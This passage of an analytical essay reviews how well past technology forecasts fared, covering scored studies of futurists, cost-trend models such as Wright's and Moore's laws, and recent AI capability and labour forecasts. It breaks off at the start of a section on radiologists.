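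Predictions about the telephone have a better record partly because they were less specific. Bell described a network but didn't say how many people would use it by 1900, so he gave no figure that could later be proved wrong. The Air Staff had to give numbers and dates because planners needed them to order hospital beds. The writers of 1912 correctly predicted that aircraft would one day devastate cities, but they gave no such details.

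## How scored technology forecasts turned out

Researchers who check old technology forecasts have mostly found that between a third and a half came true. Forecasts of what machines would be able to do have been more accurate than forecasts of how machines would change society. Cost forecasts differ in that forecasters can use past prices to calculate a margin of error in advance, though that margin becomes very wide after twenty or thirty years.

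### The "almost unblemished record"

In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim about how badly forecasters do. One lesson they draw from the spread of broadband, mobile phones and social media is that people in other fields predict the impact of technology as badly as technologists do. In support, they quote a statement that experts of all kinds have "an almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting the long-run consequences of technological innovations".

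The statement comes from the US National Academies' report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). Its example is Aristotle, who wrote in the fourth century BC that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. The power loom arrived in 1785, but slavery remained legal in some places for more than 150 years after that. The report cites no study that counted how many forecasts came true.

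Aristotle's remark is a poor test because he gave no date, and it reads more like an explanation of why Greek households kept slaves than a prediction that they would stop. If it was a prediction, it did not account for the rebound effect, in which cheaper cloth increased demand for slave-grown cotton.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, the National Academies committee is more careful. It thinks that people found it comparatively easy to predict which skills earlier machines would displace, but much harder to predict which skills would become more valuable or what new kinds of work would appear. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, correctly saw that it threatened their craft.

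Cuéllar and colleagues don't take the claim literally either. They make a long-run forecast that AI can increase employment in fields where lower prices greatly increase demand, and they evidently think it is good enough to guide policy. They point out that the United States had eleven times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970, although each programmer had become far more productive.

### Predictions from 1890 to 1940

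Wise's study is a better test of the claim. It compared predictions about technology that Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what had happened by 1976, so even the most recent predictions had 36 years to come true.

Fewer than half of the scored forecasts had come true or were coming true. This scoring was fairly generous, because it gave credit for changes still under way. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of changes in the technology itself, which supports treating capability forecasts and effect forecasts separately.

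Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so someone who doubted every bold forecast would have done no better than the forecasters. Being an expert in the particular field did not help either.

A success rate of a little under half is poor, but it is far from total failure. It also probably understates how much people could foresee. Few people publish predictions that everyone already accepts, so bold predictions are overrepresented among published ones.

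### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional forecasting. It lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each of a hundred forecasts on a five-point scale. The top two grades were for good predictions that had come true, with the highest reserved for remarkable ones. The middle grade was for "not yet", and the bottom two were for predictions that were wrong or baffling. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was in the top two, so an innovation that was only late counted as a miss. About 45 of the hundred forecasts met this standard.

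Most of the forecasts on the list are about capabilities. The four best-rated were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for short periods, human hibernation for long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

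About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but in each of the other fields, fewer than half were. Albright attributes the difference to trends that people could already see in 1967. Human hibernation had no such trend behind it, but electronic components had been getting steadily cheaper and better, which let more people experiment with them and so kept the improvement going.

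Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) quotes them as saying they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They gave the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list odds between five to one against and five to one in favour, or probabilities of about 17 to 83 per cent. This implies a probability above 83 per cent for every item on the first list.

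This overconfidence would give them a poor Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 92 per cent chance and 45 per cent of them arrived, their score would be 0.45 × 0.08² + 0.55 × 0.92², or about 0.47. A forecaster with no information who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

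Getting 45 specific innovations right over 33 years may be a considerable achievement, but it is hard to tell because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. Muehlhauser also notes that some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were too ambiguous for the judges to agree on.

Kahn and Wiener were more cautious about the future as a whole. They called their main scenarios "surprise-free" and warned that such a scenario could be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have less than a 1 per cent chance. They thought long-range planning worked better for slow, large-scale matters like education and city planning than for international crises, and they recommended building flexibility into programmes so that governments could respond to whatever happened.

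### Three science fiction writers

Tyler Cowen has responded to arguments that AI will transform the world by asking how well past thinkers predicted the future, including those who did not become famous for being right. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the firm Arb Research to study this question. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb scored predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction.

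Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the nonfiction the three produced. It marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and recorded whether it concerned technology alone or also the economy or culture. The table covers predictions for at least thirty years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The last column is the total minus the predictions about technology alone.

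| Author | All predictions | Technology alone | Effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted technology better than its effects, and Wise found the same pattern for an earlier period. The gap remains if ambiguous predictions count as wrong, but even then 31 per cent of the predictions about effects were right, compared with 42 per cent of those about technology.

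Some of the successes were far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1964 that within about fifty years satellites would let someone do business from Bali as easily as from London. But in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

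Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, so their scores did not come from safe guesses. Heinlein got 1 of 17. He also contradicted himself, predicting in one place that people would conquer the common cold and in another that they would still be looking for a cure.

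Karnofsky concludes that the three novelists were collectively mediocre but not clueless. He had a stake in the answer, because his argument that AI could make this the most important century in history relies on long-range forecasts. He adds that forecasters today take more care, gathering evidence and stating probabilities. That should help, but the novelists' scores don't measure how much.

### How much the score depends on the scorer

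A stricter marker would have given the three writers lower scores. Arb counted as correct some statements that are hard to call predictions, such as a remark that computers "may well" foster human creativity and a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Counting the ambiguous predictions as misses would reduce the overall score from 44 per cent to 37 per cent.

Scores for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions vary much more. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, wrote that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (86 per cent) had been correct or essentially correct. A software engineer then scored the list Diamandis had cited, reading each prediction strictly as written, and found 4 of 59 (7 per cent) correct.

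Volunteers who marked the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book gave scores between those already described. For 2009, they judged about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost three to one. Kurzweil evidently did worse over twenty years than over ten, though different volunteers marked the two sets. The results also depend on how one combines the marks. If one averages the marks for each of the 105 predictions for 2019, only three predictions round to "true".

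The engineer who gave Kurzweil 7 per cent also scored other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, while several others had made predictions too vague to score. A forecast of a technology's effects can be wrong even when it rests on a correct forecast of the technology's capabilities. Dixon, for example, correctly expected telephone lines to become much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

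The engineer contrasted these futurists with people who knew their subjects in detail. In 2004, the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about half of them right. In memos from the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser could become more important than any operating system. The engineer thought the futurists had done worse because they applied one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially.

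That explanation is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The engineer chose the successful forecasters from memory, already knowing they had been right, and most of their forecasts covered shorter periods. Wise found no link between specific expertise and accuracy in a collection of forecasts that had not been chosen for their success.

Scoring forecasts with language models still produces disagreement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI models to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. In a typical run, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those received the same score. Where the scores differed, the model's was usually harsher. The number of predictions found also varied between runs, ranging from 12 to 17 even for the more consistent of the two models.

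Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same people scored both groups of forecasts by the same rule. The gap in accuracy between forecasts of technology and forecasts of its effects comes from this kind of comparison, and so does the gap Albright found between computing and other fields.

### Two larger reviews

Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) collected technology forecasts from many sources to find out what made some more accurate. Karnofsky gives the forecasts' overall accuracy as 37 per cent. Of the factors Fye's team tested, only the method and the forecast horizon had a statistically significant influence. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than methods based on opinion, and shorter forecasts were more accurate than longer ones. Experts were relatively good at predicting whether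 something would happen, but quantitative methods gave better estimates of the timing.

Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses, but that result depends on how often a random guess would succeed. A random guess about whether a president will still be in office next year has a 50 per cent chance of being right. There is no such obvious figure for a forecast that engineers will build a certain machine by a certain date. Muehlhauser, who later reviewed the field, found their comparison with chance unconvincing.

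Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and reached a much more favourable result. They found the forecasts quite accurate, and Karnofsky gives the overall score as 76 per cent. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did considerably better than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. Albright had found a similar advantage for computing in a list of forecasts from 1967.

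Military forecasters may have made easier predictions, so the difference between 37 and 76 per cent doesn't show that they are twice as good as others. Armed forces also pay for much of the technology they use, so a forecast by someone close to them can partly be a plan, as Alexander Graham Bell's forecast of a telephone network was.

The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* reaches similar conclusions from wide reading rather than counting. Its author's impression is that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists judge this much better but often expect advances too soon, and show little ability to predict long-term social consequences.

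### Why few long-range forecasts can be scored

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when deciding what to fund. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts for an answer and found that he could learn surprisingly little from them. He also commissioned a new study from the researchers who wrote the 2013 review, and had trouble learning from that too.

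Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no standard of reliability. Another from the same year was that a central store of data with "wide access" would exist by 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

Other forecasts were about quantities that people routinely measure. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast had the world's population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and it reached about 6.1 billion. Both were close. Some numerical forecasts are harder to check. One forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on how each city's boundaries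 are drawn.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time judged the odds well if they gave each a 50 per cent chance, but was far too confident if they gave each 90 per cent. Most studies did not compare the forecasts with a baseline either. A forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion, so a high score means little unless it beats a simple trend line or a poll of educated people.

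Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the people who produced the most prominent long-range studies never went back to see how accurate their forecasts were. Writers who use forecasts in arguments tend to pick examples that suit them, either a few that look prophetic or a few that failed badly.

These problems are probably worse for forecasts of a technology's effects. It is easier to check whether satellites broadcast to homes than whether television has made people less sociable. Researchers can mostly score only the effects that somebody measures, so there are the fewest scored forecasts for changes in politics, culture and values, which account for much of the concern about long-run effects.

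The best-designed long-term study concerns politics and economics rather than technology. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten years. This let him calculate how well a random guesser would do. Muehlhauser checked the common claim that the experts did no better than chance beyond five years against Tetlock's figures. He found that their accuracy did decline towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. Tetlock's early results included very few forecasts of ten years or more.

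### Forecasting costs from past costs

Forecasts of a technology's cost avoid many of these problems because companies and governments record prices, each forecast gives a number and a date, and anyone can compare it with a simple extension of the trend. Forecasters commonly use two formulas.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Economists use the name more generally for a cost that falls by a constant percentage each year. If C₀ is today's cost and k is the rate of decline, the cost after t years is C₀ × e^(−kt). If k is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year and halves in about seven years.

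Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who studied the cost of building planes in 1936. In his formula, the cost of a unit depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made, not on the date. The cost is C₁ × x^(−b), where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and x is the total made so far. If b is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by about 20 per cent.

The two formulas often give the same forecast. If total production doubles every three years, a 20 per cent fall in cost with each doubling is also a steady fall of about 7 per cent a year. The forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. Under Wright's law, a government that buys more solar panels makes them cheaper sooner, while under Moore's law they would have become cheaper just as fast without its purchases. Because the output of many new technologies grows at a fairly steady percentage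 rate, past data often cannot show which formula is right.

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured the errors in forecasts of technology costs. They took cost records for 53 technologies, made forecasts from various past years using only the data available then, and compared the forecasts with later costs.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Later shocks do not cancel earlier ones, except by luck, so errors build up. A forecaster who estimates the drift from m years of data and looks τ years ahead has an error with variance

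σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The first part, σ²τ, comes from future shocks. The second part, σ²τ²/m, comes from error in estimating the trend, or drift. An estimate of the drift from m years of data has variance σ²/m. The error in that estimate repeats every year, so over τ years it is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ².

For example, suppose the drift is −0.10 a year, σ is 0.15, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. After ten years the central forecast is e^(−1), or 0.37 times today's cost. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or about 0.34, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58. If the errors are normally distributed, 95 per cent of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the central forecast. The logarithm of cost relative to today's is then between −2.14 and 0.14, so the cost is between 0.12 and 1.15 times today's. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons.

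| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a multiple of today's cost | 95% range | Chance of costing more than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1.22 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.12 to 1.15 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.87 | 2% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.004 to 0.64 | 1% |

As forecasts look further ahead, the forecaster becomes less certain how far the cost will fall but more certain that it will fall. After ten years the top of the range is about ten times the bottom, and after thirty years it is about 160 times. A range that wide is of little use for planning a factory, but the forecast is still fairly dependable on whether the technology will be cheaper in thirty years.

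The amount of past data matters more as the forecast horizon gets longer. In a thirty-year forecast based on 20 years of data, error in estimating the trend accounts for 60 per cent of the variance of the forecast error. Using 60 years of data instead would cut that variance by 40 per cent, but young technologies don't have such long records.

Farmer and Lafond found that real errors grew with the horizon roughly as their theory predicts. Their full model also lets a good or bad year influence the next, which makes the ranges wider than in this simple example. The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that the trend will continue. People also tend to keep long cost records for technologies that succeeded, so the 53 cases may make progress look steadier than it usually is.

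Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared this kind of model with expert judgement. They took experts' past cost forecasts for energy technologies, made forecasts for the same technologies with Wright's law and Moore's law, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. Overall, the models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges contained the true cost more often. The experts' ranges were usually too narrow.

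The expert and model forecasts both underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and changes in energy markets had made costs fall faster than past trends implied. The model forecasts were more accurate than the experts', although the models did not account for these changes.

### Curves that stopped too early or not at all

Even a good fit to past data can give a bad forecast if the forecaster chooses the wrong curve. Theodore Modis, a leading critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which starts nearly exponential, slows halfway, and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the year when growth reaches half the ceiling.

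In 2005 Modis, who believed he had probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history, fitted one to the growth of internet use in the early 2000s and predicted that use would level off at around 72 per cent. He called the forecast notional and accepted that later data could change the curve. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), internet use in the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

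The ceiling is difficult to estimate because it depends on small differences in recent growth. On an S-curve, the yearly percentage growth falls in a straight line as the share of users rises, and reaches zero at the ceiling. If growth was 10 per cent a year when half the population was online and 4 per cent when 62 per cent was, extending the line gives a ceiling of 70 per cent. If the second growth rate had been 6 per cent, the ceiling would be 80 per cent.

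The curve also cannot show why growth is slowing. In 2005, growth could have been slowing because nearly everyone who would ever want the internet already had it, or because going online still usually meant buying a computer and paying for a home connection. Smartphones soon made those requirements much less of an obstacle. A forecaster who assumed that people would keep needing the equipment of 2005 to go online was making the same mistake as Melville's narrator, who assumed that whalers would keep using sailing ships.

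Forecasters who expect exponential growth to continue have made the opposite mistake. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that by 2025 or earlier, progress would resemble a straight line to infinity. Growth in coal output slowed within a couple of decades.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that new technologies replace old ones before growth stops, so overall progress remains exponential. He has applied this argument well beyond computers. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year each year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year each year. U.S. life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year at the time, and the increase did not speed up.

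Kurzweil says he and Modis mainly disagree about when the S-curves will level off. Data from the early part of a curve cannot show when it will level off, because an S-curve and an exponential look almost the same until growth begins to slow. Knowing what drives the trend helps more. Around 2000, many forecasters assumed that computers would keep getting faster at the same rate because Moore's law had held for so long. Chip engineers already knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in speed, and this was mentioned in undergraduate courses.

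A trend may also continue only because people keep putting more effort into research. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity is halving about every 13 years. At that rate, the amount of research would have to double every 13 years to keep progress steady. A chart of falling costs does not show this growing effort, so a forecaster cannot tell from it whether companies or governments are about to stop funding the research.

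## How forecasts about AI have fared

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do. The main exceptions are people who already expected very fast progress, and they have guessed somewhat too high. Forecasts of AI's effects on society are harder to score, because few came with both a date and something to measure. Several well-known ones were too early, but forecasters also badly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

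### Early promises and a contest in 2021

Some founders of AI research expected success much too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. People quote these forecasts because they failed, so the forecasts may not represent what most researchers believed at the time.

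In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prize money for predicting the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One of them, MATH, consists of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved about 7 per cent of them. The forecasters' combined prediction was that the best score would be 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high.

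Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 per cent in June 2022, so almost all the progress forecasters had expected over four years happened in less than one. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, predicting a top score of 57.1 per cent when the best model reached 67.5. But they slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberate tampering.

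### The 2022 tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

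| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025.

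The superforecasters were badly wrong about these four outcomes, but the same improvements in language models produced all four, so they made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the four always came together, the chance would be 2.3 per cent, or about 1 in 43.

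Superforecasters and experts both expected too much from green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about thirty times the actual amount.

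Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but did not clearly beat predicting that trends would continue.

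The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. They asked when there would be an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

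| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date researchers forecast for tasks barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years closer in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so researchers evidently had not expected something like it so soon.

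The gap between the last two columns is stranger. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is about seventy years later. Because the answers depend so heavily on wording, the surveys are better evidence of how opinion is changing than of when to expect the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every month. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before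 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates assume that it happens this century, so they leave out the 20 per cent chance that it does not. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in roughly 2057.

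The panel's short-range forecasts already look too low. In April and May 2026, it predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

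### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Their views were unusual even among people who work on AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the result would be extremely bad.

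| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
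| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first five rows are capability forecasts. The last two concern AI's effects on the economy and on public opinion, and their median forecasts were wrong by factors of about two and three, in opposite directions. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how wrong forecasts of them can be, and two questions are too few to establish a rule. But the same people made both kinds of forecast at the same time, and the result agrees with what Wise and Arb found for older technologies.

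Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. The companies' revenue was already running at about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many forecasters assumed it would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

They also thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, but a model could also meet the company's standard by giving substantial help to people with only basic training.

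### Scoring "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies automate AI research during 2027 and soon build systems far more capable than people. They included numbers and dates so that anyone could check it later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares the real rate of progress on each measure with the rate predicted in the organisation's own scenario, AI 2027. If a quantity took twelve months to grow as much as the scenario predicted for six, the pace is 50 per cent. Overall, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about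 $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the rise may have come from the group no longer counting the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench.

The project graded itself, but *AI 2027 Tracker*, in which an outsider follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, reports a similar result. Most capability predictions are behind schedule, but those about safety and security are not. The tracker's main example of the latter is Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

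The scenario did worse on politics and competition. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened. It also put the top American company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but at the end of 2025 the leading companies were within about two months of each other. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", another influential forecast, had the same weakness. It predicted that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that freely available models would fall behind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks the prediction about freely available models as the essay's one clear mistake, with three others on track and four undecided.

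In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to measuring AI progress by benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while most real work is messier. Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes in practice. At OpenAI, that length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than "AI 2027" or an extension of METR's chart implied. If Naam is right, a forecaster can predict benchmark scores well and still expect AI to do useful work much sooner than it does.

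### Mathematics in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics surprised even people who expected a lot. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten forecasts for the year, five rated about 80 per cent likely and five about 20 per cent likely. Every model had failed on the hardest problem at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and one of the likelier forecasts was that AI would solve the hardest one in summer 2026. Several systems got perfect scores that year.

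One of the unlikely forecasts was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Some readers doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough for a journal, so Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counts the forecast as fulfilled only in spirit. In 2016 the researchers in Grace's survey had expected AI to produce such theorems routinely by about 2060.

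AI progressed more slowly on other tasks. It had not organised a wedding for a hundred guests, and it was unclear whether it could manage a child's birthday party. The blog's author estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted, but adds that tasks that are easy to specify tend to suit AI.

In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, QbitAI reported, up from about 5 per cent for the best model in July 2025. Early in the summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems during 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Each of the seven problems carried a prize of a million dollars. In November an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

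### The 47 per cent of jobs

The best-known forecast about AI and work, that AI threatens 47 per cent of American jobs, is narrower than most people think. It comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University.

Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over completely, given enough data. They then rated 702 occupations on how much each depended on three things that were hard for computers: handling objects in cluttered places, originality, and dealing with people. They trained a statistical model on the 70 examples and used it to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of American workers.

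Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could become automatable "perhaps" within a decade or two, and that they were not estimating how many would actually disappear. The figure was a forecast of what machines could do, but readers took it as a forecast of job losses. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 159 million in 2025. That refutes the popular reading but not what Frey and Osborne wrote, because wages, laws and customers' preferences also determine whether an employer replaces people with a machine.

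The estimated share of automatable jobs also depends on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, which vary a lot within the same occupation. They classed only 9 per cent of American jobs as highly automatable.

The ranking of occupations is easier to fault. Frey and Osborne gave writers and software developers about a 4 per cent probability of automation each, because their work needs originality, and gave accountants 94 per cent. Ten years later, language models were drafting text and writing code, and American employers had more accountants than in 2013. People in 2013 could reasonably expect originality to be the last thing machines would manage, but Frey and Osborne still misjudged what machines would be able to do. A government that had used their ranking to decide whom to retrain might have sent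 people into programming.

### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

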